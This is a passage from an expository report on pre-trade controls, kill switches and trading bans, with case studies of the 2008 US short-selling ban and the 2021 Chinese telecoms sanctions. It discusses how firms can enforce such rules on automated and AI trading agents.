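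ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft ones. A hard block is a default limit on the price, value or volume of orders, on the number of messages, or on how often a strategy repeats. Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. The firm should document how trading, risk management and compliance set the limits, and risk management and compliance should take part in any later change.

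The trader is excluded from the decision to override a block partly because the limits reflect the firm's risk appetite and legal duties, which the trader has no authority to waive. Citigroup's error adds a more practical reason. The trader believed that the basket was worth $58 million and, if allowed, would probably have overridden a hard block in good faith. Requiring a colleague's consent might not have prevented the error if the colleague had relied on the trader's description of the order.

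ESMA wants hard limits written into the algorithm's code where possible. This suits limits that rarely change, but an immediate ban belongs in a list that is checked before orders reach the market.

Soft blocks should trigger at lower thresholds than hard blocks and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. ESMA recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. How much this helps depends on which details the trader must re-enter. Citigroup's trader would have typed 58 million into the quantity field a second time without noticing anything wrong. Typing out the total value, $196 billion, would have been harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "OK" beneath it. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to prompt a check for unusual trading, and Citigroup's basket had set off 646 of them at once.

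According to the briefing, limits on child orders alone are not enough, because each piece can be small while the parent order is enormous. A firm should check both and keep a running total of the child orders, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot trade more than the parent order called for. Such a total could have caught the error in Knight's router, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In Citigroup's case, hundreds of parent orders passed their individual limits but no hard limit applied to their combined size, so by the same reasoning, baskets need a hard limit too.

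### Monitoring by someone who can say no

Under Article 16, alerts that help the trader and the independent risk function monitor algorithms must appear within five seconds of the event. The firm must also test its contact procedures, including those used outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times.

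Citigroup's systems produced alerts quickly enough, but the response was delayed because people did not recognise what the alerts meant or sent an email when they should have phoned. The interview study suggests that the problem was wider than one bank. One surveillance professional said that his team reviewed trading after the event. A team working that way would not have looked at the sales of 2 May until they were over. He also said that monitoring trading live would fundamentally change what compliance does.

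ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. Nor does it consider an IT department independent, because IT lacks the power to challenge them. The runaway order of May 2021 is an example of this, since the IT team had the technical means to cancel it but still asked a trading desk for permission.

Monitoring staff should also have more than one response available. ESMA describes responses ranging from cancelling orders, or stopping one algorithm in one instrument, market or client account, to withdrawing from the market or using the kill functionality. Staff may act sooner if they can choose a more limited response, because a false alarm would cost the firm less.

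Regulators are a long way from operating kill switches themselves. One who had recently left the FCA told the interviewer that a regulator could in theory see across markets in a way that no firm or exchange can, but doubted that it would notice a problem fast enough to react. About a year before Citigroup's basket reached the market, the same person predicted that "some sort of flash crash" would make the FCA return to the subject of algorithmic trading.

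### Changing the controls, and stopping someone else's algorithm

A directive may change the controls as well as use them. ESMA's examples of material changes include changes to thresholds, kill switch logic and alert triggers, so firms have to approve, timestamp and record these changes, and it is good practice to consider a retest. The pandemic-era change to Citigroup's price threshold would fall under these examples, as would a decision to exempt orders that reduce risk from the kill switch. This is another reason to choose between a complete stop and a close-only stop before an emergency.

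Under Article 11, someone designated by senior management must review a proposed material change before it goes live, and the depth of the review must match the size of the change. The firm must also have procedures for telling the traders in charge of an algorithm, the compliance function and the risk function about any change in what its systems do. Citigroup's trading desk got no such notice in November 2020. Without notice, traders can't tell a new rule from a fault, and they may work around the rule.

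Many firms buy or outsource their trading algorithms, but under RTS 6 they remain fully responsible for them. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm an unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading. The firm must be able to do so without the supplier's consent or help, so an arrangement fails this test if the firm can stop a rented agent only by calling the supplier. A gate on the firm's own premises passes more easily because the firm can reject the agent's orders whatever the supplier does, but the firm still needs its own means of cancelling orders already at the exchange.

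The interviews suggest why firms may fall short. Smaller ones often lacked the resources to build their own systems and depended on suppliers' expertise. At one firm that belonged to an international group, staff in the United States chose the technology and the suppliers. The study proposes regulating software suppliers directly and having them organise rehearsals in which many firms test their kill functionality together. These rehearsals would test what happens to a market when several participants withdraw at once, which no single firm can do alone. The study acknowledges that suppliers would probably pass on the cost.

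### The AI Act and changes in UK law

The EU's AI Act does not add a right of human override for trading agents. Its strictest requirements short of prohibition, including human oversight, apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading with AI is not currently one of them. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually and could change. Transparency duties may still apply to AI systems meant to interact directly with people.

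In the EU, the duty to be able to stop an AI agent currently comes from MiFID II and RTS 6. Their definition of algorithmic trading is broad enough to include AI, though neither was written specifically for it. The definition excludes software that only points out an opportunity to a trader, as long as no algorithm executes the trade. Once software sets an order's timing, price or quantity, the rules apply even if a person approves each order before it goes out, so a firm that uses a language model in this way still needs kill functionality.

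ESMA also asks firms to account for AI when they design pre-trade controls, because a generative model may now produce the signal that a conventional algorithm acts on. It warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This risk is greater for a model that a firm retrains often than for a fixed algorithm.

The UK is rewriting the rules it inherited from the EU. In January 2026 it was still restating MiFID II, with further structural consultations to come, according to *January 2026 Financial Regulation Monthly Breakfast* (2026). The FCA has since proposed moving provisions of RTS 7, the counterpart of RTS 6 for trading venues, into its own handbook and revoking RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements, as reported in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The same package includes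 proposed guidance for venues on outages, according to Linklaters' *FCA advances package of equity market transparency reforms*. These proposals concern the duties of trading venues more than a firm's ability to stop its own agents.

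## The 2008 US short-selling ban: a new rule imposed overnight

In September 2008 the SEC banned short sales of about 800 financial stocks overnight. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Trading software routinely handled such sales, and firms had less than a day to make their systems reject them. Each firm had to turn the SEC's order into automated checks, and do the same for later amendments.

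### The order of 18 September

Bank shares were falling after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and many people blamed short sellers. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) traces how the restrictions built up. In July the SEC had acted against naked short selling, in which the seller fails to borrow the shares and deliver them, in 19 financial stocks. On Wednesday 17 September it banned naked short selling in all US stocks. On Thursday the UK's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), banned short sales in 32 financial stocks. After the US market closed that day, the SEC banned all short sales in a list of financial stocks, which it said numbered 799 but actually numbered 797.

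In its *Emergency Order Pursuant to Section 12(k)(2)*, the SEC (2008) argued that a sudden fall in a bank's share price can make people doubt the bank's health, and that these doubts can threaten its survival even if they are unfounded. The SEC also faced political pressure. Senators Schumer and Clinton had appealed on the Wednesday for a ban, according to The New York Sun's *SEC Temporarily Bans Short Selling*.

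Section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act allows the SEC to impose restrictions "summarily", without the usual public consultation, if it finds the order necessary to maintain or restore fair and orderly markets. The first order could last ten business days, and the SEC could extend it to a total of 30 calendar days if the emergency continued. The SEC therefore had to reconsider the ban, whereas nobody at Citigroup had to reconsider the price threshold the bank loosened in March 2020.

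The ban took effect at 12:01 a.m. on Friday, nine and a half hours before the exchanges opened. Even a firm that began work when trading closed at 4 p.m. on Thursday would have had only 17 and a half hours before the opening. Friday was also a quarterly expiry day for options and futures, when trading is unusually heavy.

### The first version as a machine rule

The SEC banned short sales of "any publicly traded securities" of the listed firms, which seemed to include their bonds. Its staff then narrowed the ban to shares whose ticker symbols were in the order, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Imposes Additional Limits on Short Selling* (2008). The law firm Baker Donelson telephoned the SEC and learned that the ban covered only common stock, according to its *SEC Issues Short Selling Emergency Order* (2008). A gate could easily apply the narrower reading by matching symbols, but a programmer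 working from the order alone would have blocked more than the SEC intended.

The market access rule was still two years away, so the SEC did not yet require every broker to have a gate. A gate enforcing the ban would have needed a rule like this:

```
VERSION 1 (from 12:01 a.m., 19 September)

Reject the order if:
  side   = sell short
  symbol = on the SEC's list of 797
  date   = up to 11:59 p.m., 2 October
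  and no exemption applies

Exemptions:
  A. Market maker selling as part of genuine
     market making in the stock
  B. Sale caused by the automatic exercise or
     assignment, at expiry, of an option held
     before the ban
  C. On 19 September only: market maker hedging
     genuine market making in derivatives on
     the stock
```

The SEC had good reason to exempt market makers, who often sell shares they do not yet own to fill customers' buy orders. In September 1931 the New York Stock Exchange banned all short sales, including those by market makers. Boehmer and colleagues describe the result as something like a short squeeze, in which buyers pushed up prices because they knew that few people could sell to them.

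Most firms could have ignored exemptions A and C. A hedge fund that was not a market maker could reject every short sale in the 797 symbols. Exemption B would rarely have affected the gate, because the clearing house handles the exercise of options and no new order goes to the exchange. Only market makers needed a gate that could tell permitted short sales from banned ones.

Even the first condition depends on the firm knowing its position, because the seller has to mark each order as long or short. A gate that relied on the mark would have let through the unmarked short sales that Knight's router sent in 2012.

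The gate would also have missed orders still resting from Thursday. The SEC had prohibited the sale itself as well as sending the order, so firms had to find and cancel those resting orders before the open.

### The weekend rewrite

Exemption C expired at 11:59 p.m. on Friday. Without it, options market makers could not have hedged by selling short on Monday. SEC staff had already recommended keeping it for the life of the ban, but the commissioners had to approve the change, which they did on Sunday. In its *Amendment to Emergency Order*, the SEC (2008) also let the exchanges choose the banned stocks, because its own list, built from industry codes, had missed some financial firms.

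```
VERSION 2 (from 21 September)

Reject the order if:
  side   = sell short
  symbol = on the current list published by the
           exchange that lists the stock    [changed]
  date   = up to 11:59 p.m., 2 October
  and no exemption applies

Exemptions:
  A. As before
  B. As before, and sales caused by settling
     futures held before the ban            [changed]
  C. Market maker hedging genuine market making
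     in derivatives on the stock, or in funds
     that hold it, UNLESS
       - the customer's position dates from after
         12:01 a.m., 22 September, and
       - the market maker knows that the trade
         creates or increases the customer's net
         short position in the company      [changed]
  D. Sale by the writer of a call option whose
     holder has exercised it                [new]
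  E. Sale of restricted shares under Rule 144,
     because the seller owns them           [new]
```

The symbol test now depended on lists that the exchanges published on their websites and kept changing. The New York Stock Exchange added 32 stocks on Monday, 44 on Tuesday and another 29 by Friday. Some were banks that the SEC had overlooked, and others were industrial companies with large finance arms, such as General Electric. Boehmer and colleagues counted 931 stocks that appeared on the SEC's list or an exchange's. Companies could also ask to be removed, and eight did. Some of these were brokers and asset managers, which may have worried about looking hypocritical because they earned money from short selling. A trading firm that copied the SEC's original list and never updated it would have allowed banned short sales and blocked lawful ones.

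The new condition in exemption C is much harder to automate, because a lawful order and an illegal one can be identical in every field. Suppose an options market maker has just sold put options on Citigroup shares to two customers. A put gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value as the shares fall. To offset its own losses if that happens, the market maker sends two orders at 10 a.m. on Monday, each to sell short 5,000 Citigroup shares. The first customer owns plenty of Citigroup shares and bought the puts as insurance, so the first order is lawful. The second customer owns none and is betting on a fall, so the second order is illegal if the market maker knows this and lawful otherwise.

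Different people and systems held the information a gate would have needed:

| Question for the gate | Where the answer was |
|---|---|
| Is this a short sale? | The mark on the order, if the firm had its own position right |
| Is the stock banned? | The exchanges' websites |
| Is the seller a market maker in this stock? | Registration records, which a firm could load in advance |
| Is the sale part of genuine market making? | The purpose of the trade, which the order did not state |
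| Is the customer increasing a net short position? | The customer's holdings, including any at other firms |
| Does the market maker know? | The minds and perhaps the files of its staff |

A market maker could have handled the unanswerable questions by having its traders declare which exemption applied to each order. The gate would check that the desk was entitled to claim it, and compliance staff would later review a sample of the claims. This control is weaker because the gate checks only the declaration, but it leaves evidence to examine. Hedging software could not make the declaration without access to what the sales staff had learned about the customer. It is also unclear whether a firm "knows" information in its database that no employee has read.

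Boehmer and colleagues suspect that the condition mainly gave market makers a reason not to learn their customers' positions. The SEC did require those relying on the exemption to post the restriction on their websites, and Nasdaq relayed this requirement to market makers in a memo. Customers could read about the limit there, but the posting gave market makers no information about customers' holdings.

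### An expiry date that depended on the president

On 2 October, the last day of the original ban, the SEC extended it. *Order Extending Emergency Order* (SEC, 2008) set the ban to end three business days after the president signed the bank bailout law or at 11:59 p.m. on 17 October, whichever came first.

```
VERSION 3 (from 2 October)

  date = up to the earlier of
           three business days after the president
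           signs H.R. 1424, and
           11:59 p.m., 17 October           [changed]
  All other conditions as in version 2

VERSION 4 (after the signing on 3 October)

  date = up to 11:59 p.m., 8 October        [changed]
```

Version 3 is precise, but no trading system could have worked out the end date alone. President Bush signed the law on the afternoon of Friday 3 October, and the SEC then announced that the ban would end the following Wednesday, 8 October. Somebody at each firm had to enter that date. A cautious firm would have entered 17 October as a provisional limit and replaced it with the actual date after the announcement. Without the second change, the gate would have kept rejecting lawful sales for more than a week. A firm also needs to keep each version with its dates so that it can later establish which rule applied to a given order.

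### What a list of symbols misses

During the ban, investors could still profit from a fall in a bank's shares without selling them short. They could legally buy puts on a stock covered by the ban, although the law firm Curtis (2008) warned that exercising them could lead to a prohibited short sale. WilmerHale noted that investors could also sell call options, or sell short an exchange-traded fund that held the covered stocks, unless the fund was itself on the list. An automated check for the 797 symbols on the list would have allowed all of these trades.

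The SEC could not have closed every gap, because swaps, private contracts whose value can follow a share price, were largely outside its authority, as the SEC (2008) acknowledged in a staff statement on the amendments. It tried to reach these trades indirectly through the condition about customers' net short positions, which restricted the market maker's hedge.

The FSA defined its ban by exposure instead. Traders could not create or increase a net short position in the companies concerned through any instrument, including futures and options, according to *SEC and FSA ban short selling on financials*, a report by Risk.net. This rule closes more gaps but is harder to automate. To check an order, the gate has to work out how far each derivative's value moves with the share price, then add up the trader's shares and derivatives in each company.

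Neither regulator made investors close existing short positions. A fund that had sold Citigroup short on Wednesday could keep the position and profit if the shares fell further. It could also buy the shares back, because a purchase does not meet the first condition of the US rule. The ban therefore worked like a close-only restriction on existing short positions.

Battalio and Schultz (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty and Market Liquidity*, found that investors seeking short exposure to financial stocks did not move to the options market. Some may have shorted other companies' shares instead. On 19 September, short sales made up 30.4% of trading in a group of similar stocks outside the ban, up from an average of 18.4% in the preceding weeks. Boehmer and colleagues offer this substitution as one explanation, but traders may also have been rushing to sell before the ban spread, and 19 September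 was an expiry day.

### What the ban did to trading

Boehmer and colleagues used records of every short sale on three large US trading venues from August to October 2008. They paired 727 banned stocks with 727 that were never banned. The stocks in each pair had the same listing exchange and were similar in company size and trading volume, and either both or neither had listed options. The researchers then estimated this equation:

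*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + β*D*ᵢₜ + θ*X*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

*Y* is the gap between the two stocks in pair *i* on day *t*, for example in their trading costs. *D* is 1 on days when the ban applied and 0 on other days. α removes any lasting difference between the two stocks, *X* adjusts for changes in their size, volume, volatility and price, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of interest, β, is the change in the gap during the ban.

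The averages below are for the 665 sample stocks on the SEC's original list, while the estimated effects come from all 727 pairs. The effective spread is roughly the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it, as a percentage of its price. The daily range is the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices, also as a percentage of the price.

| Measure | Banned stocks, before → during | Comparison stocks, before → during | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
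|---|---|---|---|
| Short sales as a share of volume | 21.4% → 10.0% | 18.4% → 17.0% | −10.7 |
| Effective spread | 2.78% → 4.26% | 2.56% → 3.62% | +0.35 |
| Daily price range | 5.09% → 9.33% | 5.48% → 9.30% | +1.44 |

The effect was strongest in the largest quarter of the banned companies. Short sales in their shares fell from 28.2% of volume to 6.6%, and the effective spread rose from 0.29% to 0.76%. An investor who bought and then sold $10,000 of these shares paid about $76 in spread costs during the ban, compared with $29 at other times. In the smallest quarter, shorting hardly changed and spreads did not widen measurably.

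The evidence on spreads is strong because they also widened for companies that joined the list later, and began to narrow in the first week after the ban ended. The evidence on volatility is weaker because bank shares were moving sharply on news about the bailout, and the daily range did not fall immediately when the ban expired. Boehmer and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the volatility evidence about the ban's effect on market quality.

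The remaining short sales probably came from exempt market makers. Boehmer and colleagues think trading became more expensive because the exemption left out many algorithmic traders, who did similar work without being registered as market makers. If they are right, the damage came partly from how the SEC wrote the exemption. Registration is easy to check, but it was a poor guide to who was supplying the market with shares. Their own test does not support this explanation, because stocks that traded more on BATS, a venue popular with high-speed firms, mostly fared no worse than others. They point out, though, that a stock's share of trading on BATS may be a poor measure of informal market making.

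### Did it protect the banks?

On 19 September the banned stocks rose by 6.7% on average, compared with 3.5% for their matches. The ban may not have caused the difference, because the Treasury announced its plan to buy banks' bad assets on the same day, and the gain did not disappear when short selling resumed. To separate the two effects, Boehmer and colleagues looked at 62 companies that joined the list later, many of them industrial firms with less to gain from a bailout. These companies' shares got no lift from the ban and did worse than their matches while it lasted.

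This is good evidence that the ban did not raise prices in general, but weaker evidence about the SEC's main fear, because General Electric was not at risk of a run by depositors in the way a bank was. Boehmer and colleagues accept that short sellers could in theory profit by frightening a bank's customers into a run, and that supporting bank shares might then have been worthwhile. They doubt the benefit was large enough to justify the cost to everyone else who traded.

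Later judgments of the ban were mostly unfavourable. Battalio, Mehran and Schultz (2012), in *Market Declines*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, concluded that it had failed to slow the fall in financial stocks. *Are Short Selling Restrictions Effective* (2023), a paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, explains that such verdicts are difficult to reach because regulators usually impose bans in response to events that also move prices, and because the bans stop useful short selling, such as hedging, along with any that does harm. Nobody can observe how bank shares would have traded that month without the ban. The evidence that it raised trading costs is much stronger than the evidence of any benefit.

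### South Korea's ban and its detection system

South Korea also imposed a sudden ban, but used the time to build a system for enforcing a narrower rule. It banned short selling in November 2023 after finding naked short sales by several global investment banks (The Korea Times, 2025). Naked short sales are hard to detect because an order does not show whether the seller has borrowed the shares. In June 2024 the Financial Services Commission (FSC) extended the ban to 30 March 2025 so that the Korea Exchange could finish a central detection system (FSC, *Short Sale Ban Extended Until March 30, 2025*, 2024). Institutional investors send the system their share balances and off-exchange trades, and it compares these with their orders to find naked short sales within three days (FSC, *Short Sale Reform Measures Introduced to Prevent Illegal Trading Activities*, 2024). This is too slow to stop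 a trade, so investors also need their own systems to block such orders in advance, and brokers must verify that clients have them before sending their short sales to the market. By late March 2025, 21 institutions that had made about 81% of short sales before the ban were taking part in the central system (FSC, *Stock Short Selling to be Fully Reinstated from March 31*, 2025). Short selling resumed on 31 March in all stocks, compared with 350 before the ban (The Asia Business Daily, *Full Resumption of Short Selling on the 31st*, 2025). The full ban was easy to enforce from the first day, but it also stopped lawful short selling for nearly 17 months while firms and the exchange built the systems for the narrower rule.

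## Restricted lists and the 2021 Chinese telecoms reversal

The SEC had to draw up its list of banned stocks overnight, but large banks and brokers always maintain a *restricted list* of securities in which they forbid some or all trading for legal or compliance reasons. Compliance officers use these lists routinely, and they work well when everyone agrees which securities belong on them. In January 2021, nobody could be sure whether three Chinese telecom companies belonged on them, because the New York Stock Exchange changed course twice in a week.

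### Why a name goes on the list

Firms restrict a security for several reasons, and each calls for a different ban. A bank advising on a takeover that is about to become public usually stops trading the shares for itself, bars its employees from trading them and stops recommending them, but clients may still place orders on their own initiative. Sanctions can forbid anyone in the country from buying the security. If the law caps foreign ownership of an airline, a foreign fund near the cap has to stop buying but may sell.

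A *watch list* is a confidential list of securities that compliance staff monitor, usually without restricting trading. The two lists were already standard when staff of the US regulator visited 23 brokers for the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990). Typical practice was as follows:

| | Restricted list | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| When a name goes on | A deal is about to become public | The bank has confidential information about the company |
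| Who knows | Most staff, who saw an "R" beside the name on their screens | Compliance or legal staff and a few senior managers |
| Effect on trading | Bans the firm's own trades, employees' trades and recommendations | Often none, but compliance reviews trades afterwards |
| If someone trades anyway | The firm usually cancels the trade | The firm rarely cancels it, but may investigate |

By these standards, the officer who banned trading in the brewer's shares was strict. Many firms would have put the brewer on the watch list and let the traders continue, since the traders knew nothing of the loan. The SEC had never required a firm to stop trading in that situation, though it had warned that continuing would make it harder to prove that the information had stayed in the lending department. This is even harder to prove with software, because an agent that can search the bank's internal documents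 may have read the loan file even if the traders know nothing of it.

Brokers told SEC staff that securities often stayed on the watch list too long because people focused on adding names and forgot to remove them. NASD (1991), then the self-regulatory body for US brokers, told firms to record the date and time each security was added to or removed from the restricted list, along with a contact person who could explain the change.

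### One broker's restriction tool

Interactive Brokers, whose customers include hedge funds and financial advisers, offers a tool for setting such restrictions. A compliance officer selects securities, or a saved list of them, and blocks buying, selling, short selling or all three. She can exempt orders that close existing positions, set an end date and apply the restriction to particular accounts or users. She can also upload changes in a file of up to 10,000 lines or have her firm's software send them automatically.

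A new restriction can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, but a change to the rules of an existing one applies immediately. If the officer created a restriction on the brewer at 10:40, agents might keep buying until 10:55. She could avoid the delay by attaching a restriction to every account in advance and adding the brewer to its rules at 10:40.

An old whitelist entry could override her ban entirely. The whitelist permits trading in chosen symbols and their derivatives, and it overrides any restriction on those symbols that the officer hasn't specifically protected. If a colleague whitelisted the brewer last year and forgot about it, the agents could keep trading. A compliance ban therefore needs that protection from the start.

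The tool's holding restrictions only send a notification when an account's holdings breach a limit; they don't block the trade. A fund that relied on one to stay below an ownership cap could exceed the cap if an agent was buying at night and nobody read the message. To enforce the cap, the fund would have to block further purchases with a trading restriction before the holding reached it.

### How a ban gives away a secret

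When a firm stops trading a single company's shares, it can reveal that it knows something about the company. Brokers that made markets in a company's shares told SEC staff that withdrawing suddenly would clearly tip off outsiders. Some instead told their market makers to stay passive, filling orders that customers brought to them but not building up positions. For an agent, that is a new rule rather than a ban, and the gate would need data showing which orders came from customers.

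Secrets can also leak inside the firm. A few regional brokers cancelled employees' trades in watch-list securities without giving a reason. SEC staff thought the cancellation was probably a clear tip, since the employee could guess the reason.

A gate makes it somewhat easier to keep a restricted list secret because it can enforce the list without any trader or agent having read it. But each rejection still reveals one name, so an agent that trades widely and records its rejections would gradually reconstruct the list, even if nobody asked it to.

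A firm can limit what each rejection reveals by returning the same neutral code for a banned security as for a breached limit. Without an explanation, however, the agent may keep resending the order, split it up or try another broker. An explanation prevents this, and Interactive Brokers lets the compliance officer write a message that appears when a restriction blocks a trade. But a message such as "Restricted: loan default expected" would reveal confidential information to the trader. A language-model agent might repeat the message in a report to a client, or conclude that the brewing industry is in trouble and sell a competitor's shares, which the gate would allow.

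When the reason for a ban is public, as with sanctions, the firm loses nothing by explaining it. For a confidential ban, the firm could tell the agent not to resend the order or try another route, use the same wording for every compliance rejection, and keep the reason in a record that only compliance staff can read. This works best when the list has hundreds of names, mostly there for routine reasons, because rejections are then common and each one reveals very little. If a firm restricts only two companies a year, each rejection reveals a great deal.

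### Three announcements in seven days

The telecoms ban came from a public order. On 12 November 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13959, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing the Threat From Securities Investments That Finance Communist Chinese Military Companies* (2020). From 9:30 a.m. on 11 January 2021, it prohibited Americans from any "transaction", defined as a purchase, in the publicly traded securities of companies that the US government linked to China's military. Its annex named 31 companies without ticker symbols. The list included the parents of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, but not those three subsidiaries, whose shares traded in New York.

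On 28 December the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, published answers to common questions about the order, which Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Sanctions Targeting Communist Chinese Military Companies* (2020) sets out. Under answer 857, the ban covered a subsidiary only after the government had listed it and 60 days had passed. Under answer 858, it covered any entity whose name "exactly or closely matches" a listed one. China Mobile was an unlisted subsidiary with a similar name, so buying its shares was allowed under the first answer and banned under the second. Firms couldn't resolve the conflict by applying OFAC's usual rule, which extends sanctions to any company that a listed one owns by 50% or more, because this order was an exception, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Morrison & Foerster Discusses U.S. Treasury Sanctions on Chinese Military Companies* (2021) noted.

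On Thursday 31 December the NYSE (2020) announced that it would delist all three companies. It would suspend trading on 7 January, or on 11 January if the clearing house agreed to settle trades made on 7 and 8 January. US share trades then took two business days to settle, so a trade made on 7 January would not settle until 11 January, the day the ban began.

On Monday 4 January, the NYSE (2021) dropped its plan to delist the three Chinese telecoms after consulting regulators about answer 857. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, called the exchange's president the next day to object, according to Reuters's *NYSE to delist three Chinese telecoms in dizzying about-face* (McCrank and Sen, 2021). OFAC also told the exchange that the order did cover the three companies. On Wednesday 6 January, the NYSE (2021) revived the delisting and set the suspension for 4:00 a.m. on 11 January. OFAC published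 its new guidance only after that announcement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Reverses Course Again With Plan to Delist Chinese Telecoms* (2021).

### What obedient software would have done

If a fund had owned $10 million of China Mobile shares and let its software act on each announcement when the market next opened, the software would have sold the shares on Monday, bought them back on Tuesday and sold them again by Thursday. McCrank and Sen reported that prices fell after the first and third announcements and rose after the second. If the fund had paid 6% more than Monday's price to buy the shares back and then sold them at Monday's price, it would have lost $600,000. On Tuesday, NDTV quoted an analyst who expected some funds that had been obliged to sell to start buying back.

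The law did not require the fund to make any of these trades. The fund could lawfully buy the shares until 9:30 a.m. on 11 January, and the order gave existing holders until 11 November to sell. On the Monday, OFAC had confirmed that nobody had to sell before 11 January, according to Willkie's *OFAC issues FAQ to clarify Executive Order 13959* (2021).

A gate following the same announcements would have done no harm, provided it stored a start time with each entry. It would have added the three companies on 31 December, removed them on 4 January, restored them on 6 January and rejected its first order on 11 January. A gate that applied each entry at once would have blocked lawful trades, but staff could have lifted the block by deleting the entry, whereas a sale costs more to reverse. While a directive's meaning is in dispute, software can safely update the list, but a person should decide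 whether to sell.

News reports are an even less reliable source of instructions. McCrank and Sen write that the order "does not ban purchases by U.S. investors until November", but November was the deadline for selling. An American investor's agent that took its rule from their article could have kept buying the companies' shares in Hong Kong for ten months.

### What a ban by name must specify

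A ban should identify each security by a code, because similarity between names is a poor guide. OFAC gave no criteria for a close match, as K2 Integrity pointed out. A programmer might try dividing the number of words two names share by the number of different words in both, ignoring terms such as "Limited" and "Group":

| Company traded in New York | Name in the annex | Score | Did the ban cover it? |
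|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications | 2/3 = 0.67 | Yes |
| China Telecom | China Telecommunications | 1/3 = 0.33 | Yes |
| China Southern Airlines | China Telecommunications | 1/4 = 0.25 | No |
| China Unicom (Hong Kong) | China United Network Communications | 1/7 = 0.14 | Yes |

Any threshold low enough to catch China Unicom would also ban an unrelated airline. On 8 January OFAC added the three subsidiaries and their tickers to its list. It also issued a licence that let Americans trade other companies with similar names until 28 January, according to Paul, Weiss' *Update on Communist Chinese Military Companies (CCMCs) Sanctions* (2021). In June 2021 a new order replaced most of the first one, and the ban now applies only to exact name matches, according to OFAC's *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*.

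Exact matching works only if the list is right. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed "Luokong Technology Corporation", but the company's name was Luokung Technology Corp. The department corrected the entry on 9 March. OFAC explained that the correction restarted the 60-day countdown and moved the start of the ban from 15 March to 8 May. A gate that compared names would have missed the company, while one that used its ticker and never received the correction would have banned it nearly eight weeks early. A court suspended the ban on 5 May, before it took effect (Willkie's *OFAC issues frequently asked question related to Luokung Technology Corp* (2021)).

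A ticker identifies only one of a company's securities. The three New York tickers belonged to American depositary shares, which represent shares held abroad, but the order applied to the companies' securities on any market. A trading firm therefore has to match each company's name to the codes for all its shares and bonds, and keep that list current.

A gate needs more data to cover derivatives and funds. The order covered options, futures and any fund that held a banned security, however small the holding, so a gate would have needed an up-to-date list of every fund's investments. On 6 January OFAC added that Americans could still trade a fund that was seeking to sell its banned holdings (Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Publishes Frequently Asked Questions on Communist Chinese Military Companies* (2021)). A list of investments doesn't show whether a fund's managers plan to sell them, so somebody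 would have had to ask. Firms face a similar problem with inside information. Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*, which summarises a 2012 SEC staff review, describes brokers extending their trading reviews to swaps, loans, warrants and exchange-traded funds.

A ban needs a start date, time and time zone, and it must state whether it applies to the trade or to its settlement. OFAC did not specify until 6 January that the trade date counted. The exchange suspended trading five and a half hours before the legal ban began.

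The selling period caused as much confusion as the start. The original order set a deadline for selling but did not clearly require anyone to sell. An amendment of 13 January made selling compulsory. The current version gives investors 365 days from a company's listing to sell. After that, they may keep the shares but need OFAC's permission to sell them. A gate would apply this as a close-only restriction for a year and a complete ban afterwards. An agent following only the January version would sell everything by the deadline, even though its owner might have preferred to keep the shares until the ban ended.

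A gate that checks orders also misses purchases made without one, such as automatic reinvestment of a dividend in a banned company's shares, which OFAC's current rules treat as a prohibited purchase. When financial firms reject a prohibited transaction, they must report it to OFAC within 10 business days, so the gate has to give the compliance department the reason for a rejection even if it withholds that reason from the agent.

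### An employee's own agent

A bank can screen its own agents' orders before they reach the market, but not the orders an employee's personal agent places through an outside broker. More than 150,000 customers of Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, have opened accounts for AI agents since May, according to a 2026 article on Mondaq, a website for legal commentary. Such an agent might trade shares in its owner's employer while the owner has inside information about the company.

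The article imagines an executive who tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her investments. She has £1 million invested, including £250,000 in those shares. She then moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent doesn't monitor. The shares now make up 31% of what it monitors, so it sells £50,000 worth to get back to 25%. She may have done nothing wrong if she moved the cash to buy a house, but if she moved it because she knew next week's results would be bad, she may have used inside information to trade without giving an instruction to sell.

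Stopping the agent can also be unlawful, because the UK's market abuse rules forbid using inside information to cancel or change an existing order. An executive who cancels her agent's sell order after learning of a takeover bid keeps shares that she knows are about to rise. Completing the sale might be lawful if she was obliged to make it before she learned of the bid, but a standing instruction that she can withdraw at any time may not count as such an obligation.

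The same rule complicates the brewer example if the bank trades in the UK. When the officer learned of the coming default, the bank already had orders to buy the brewer's shares waiting at the exchange. Cancelling them because of that news would spare the bank a loss and might count as insider dealing. Compliance staff therefore need legal advice on waiting orders before an emergency, so that a ban on new orders doesn't automatically cancel existing ones when that would be illegal.

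An employer has only limited control over an employee's personal agent. NASD's guidance required US brokers to obtain trade confirmations for employees' accounts at other firms, but these arrive after the trade. An employer could send its restricted list to the agent, but that would reveal the list to the employee and perhaps to the company running the agent. Senior managers of listed companies also generally may not trade their company's shares during closed periods before financial results. In 2024 the FCA fined a former Wizz Air executive £123,500 for trading in closed periods and failing to report trades. No AI was involved, but an agent without those dates could easily make the same trades.

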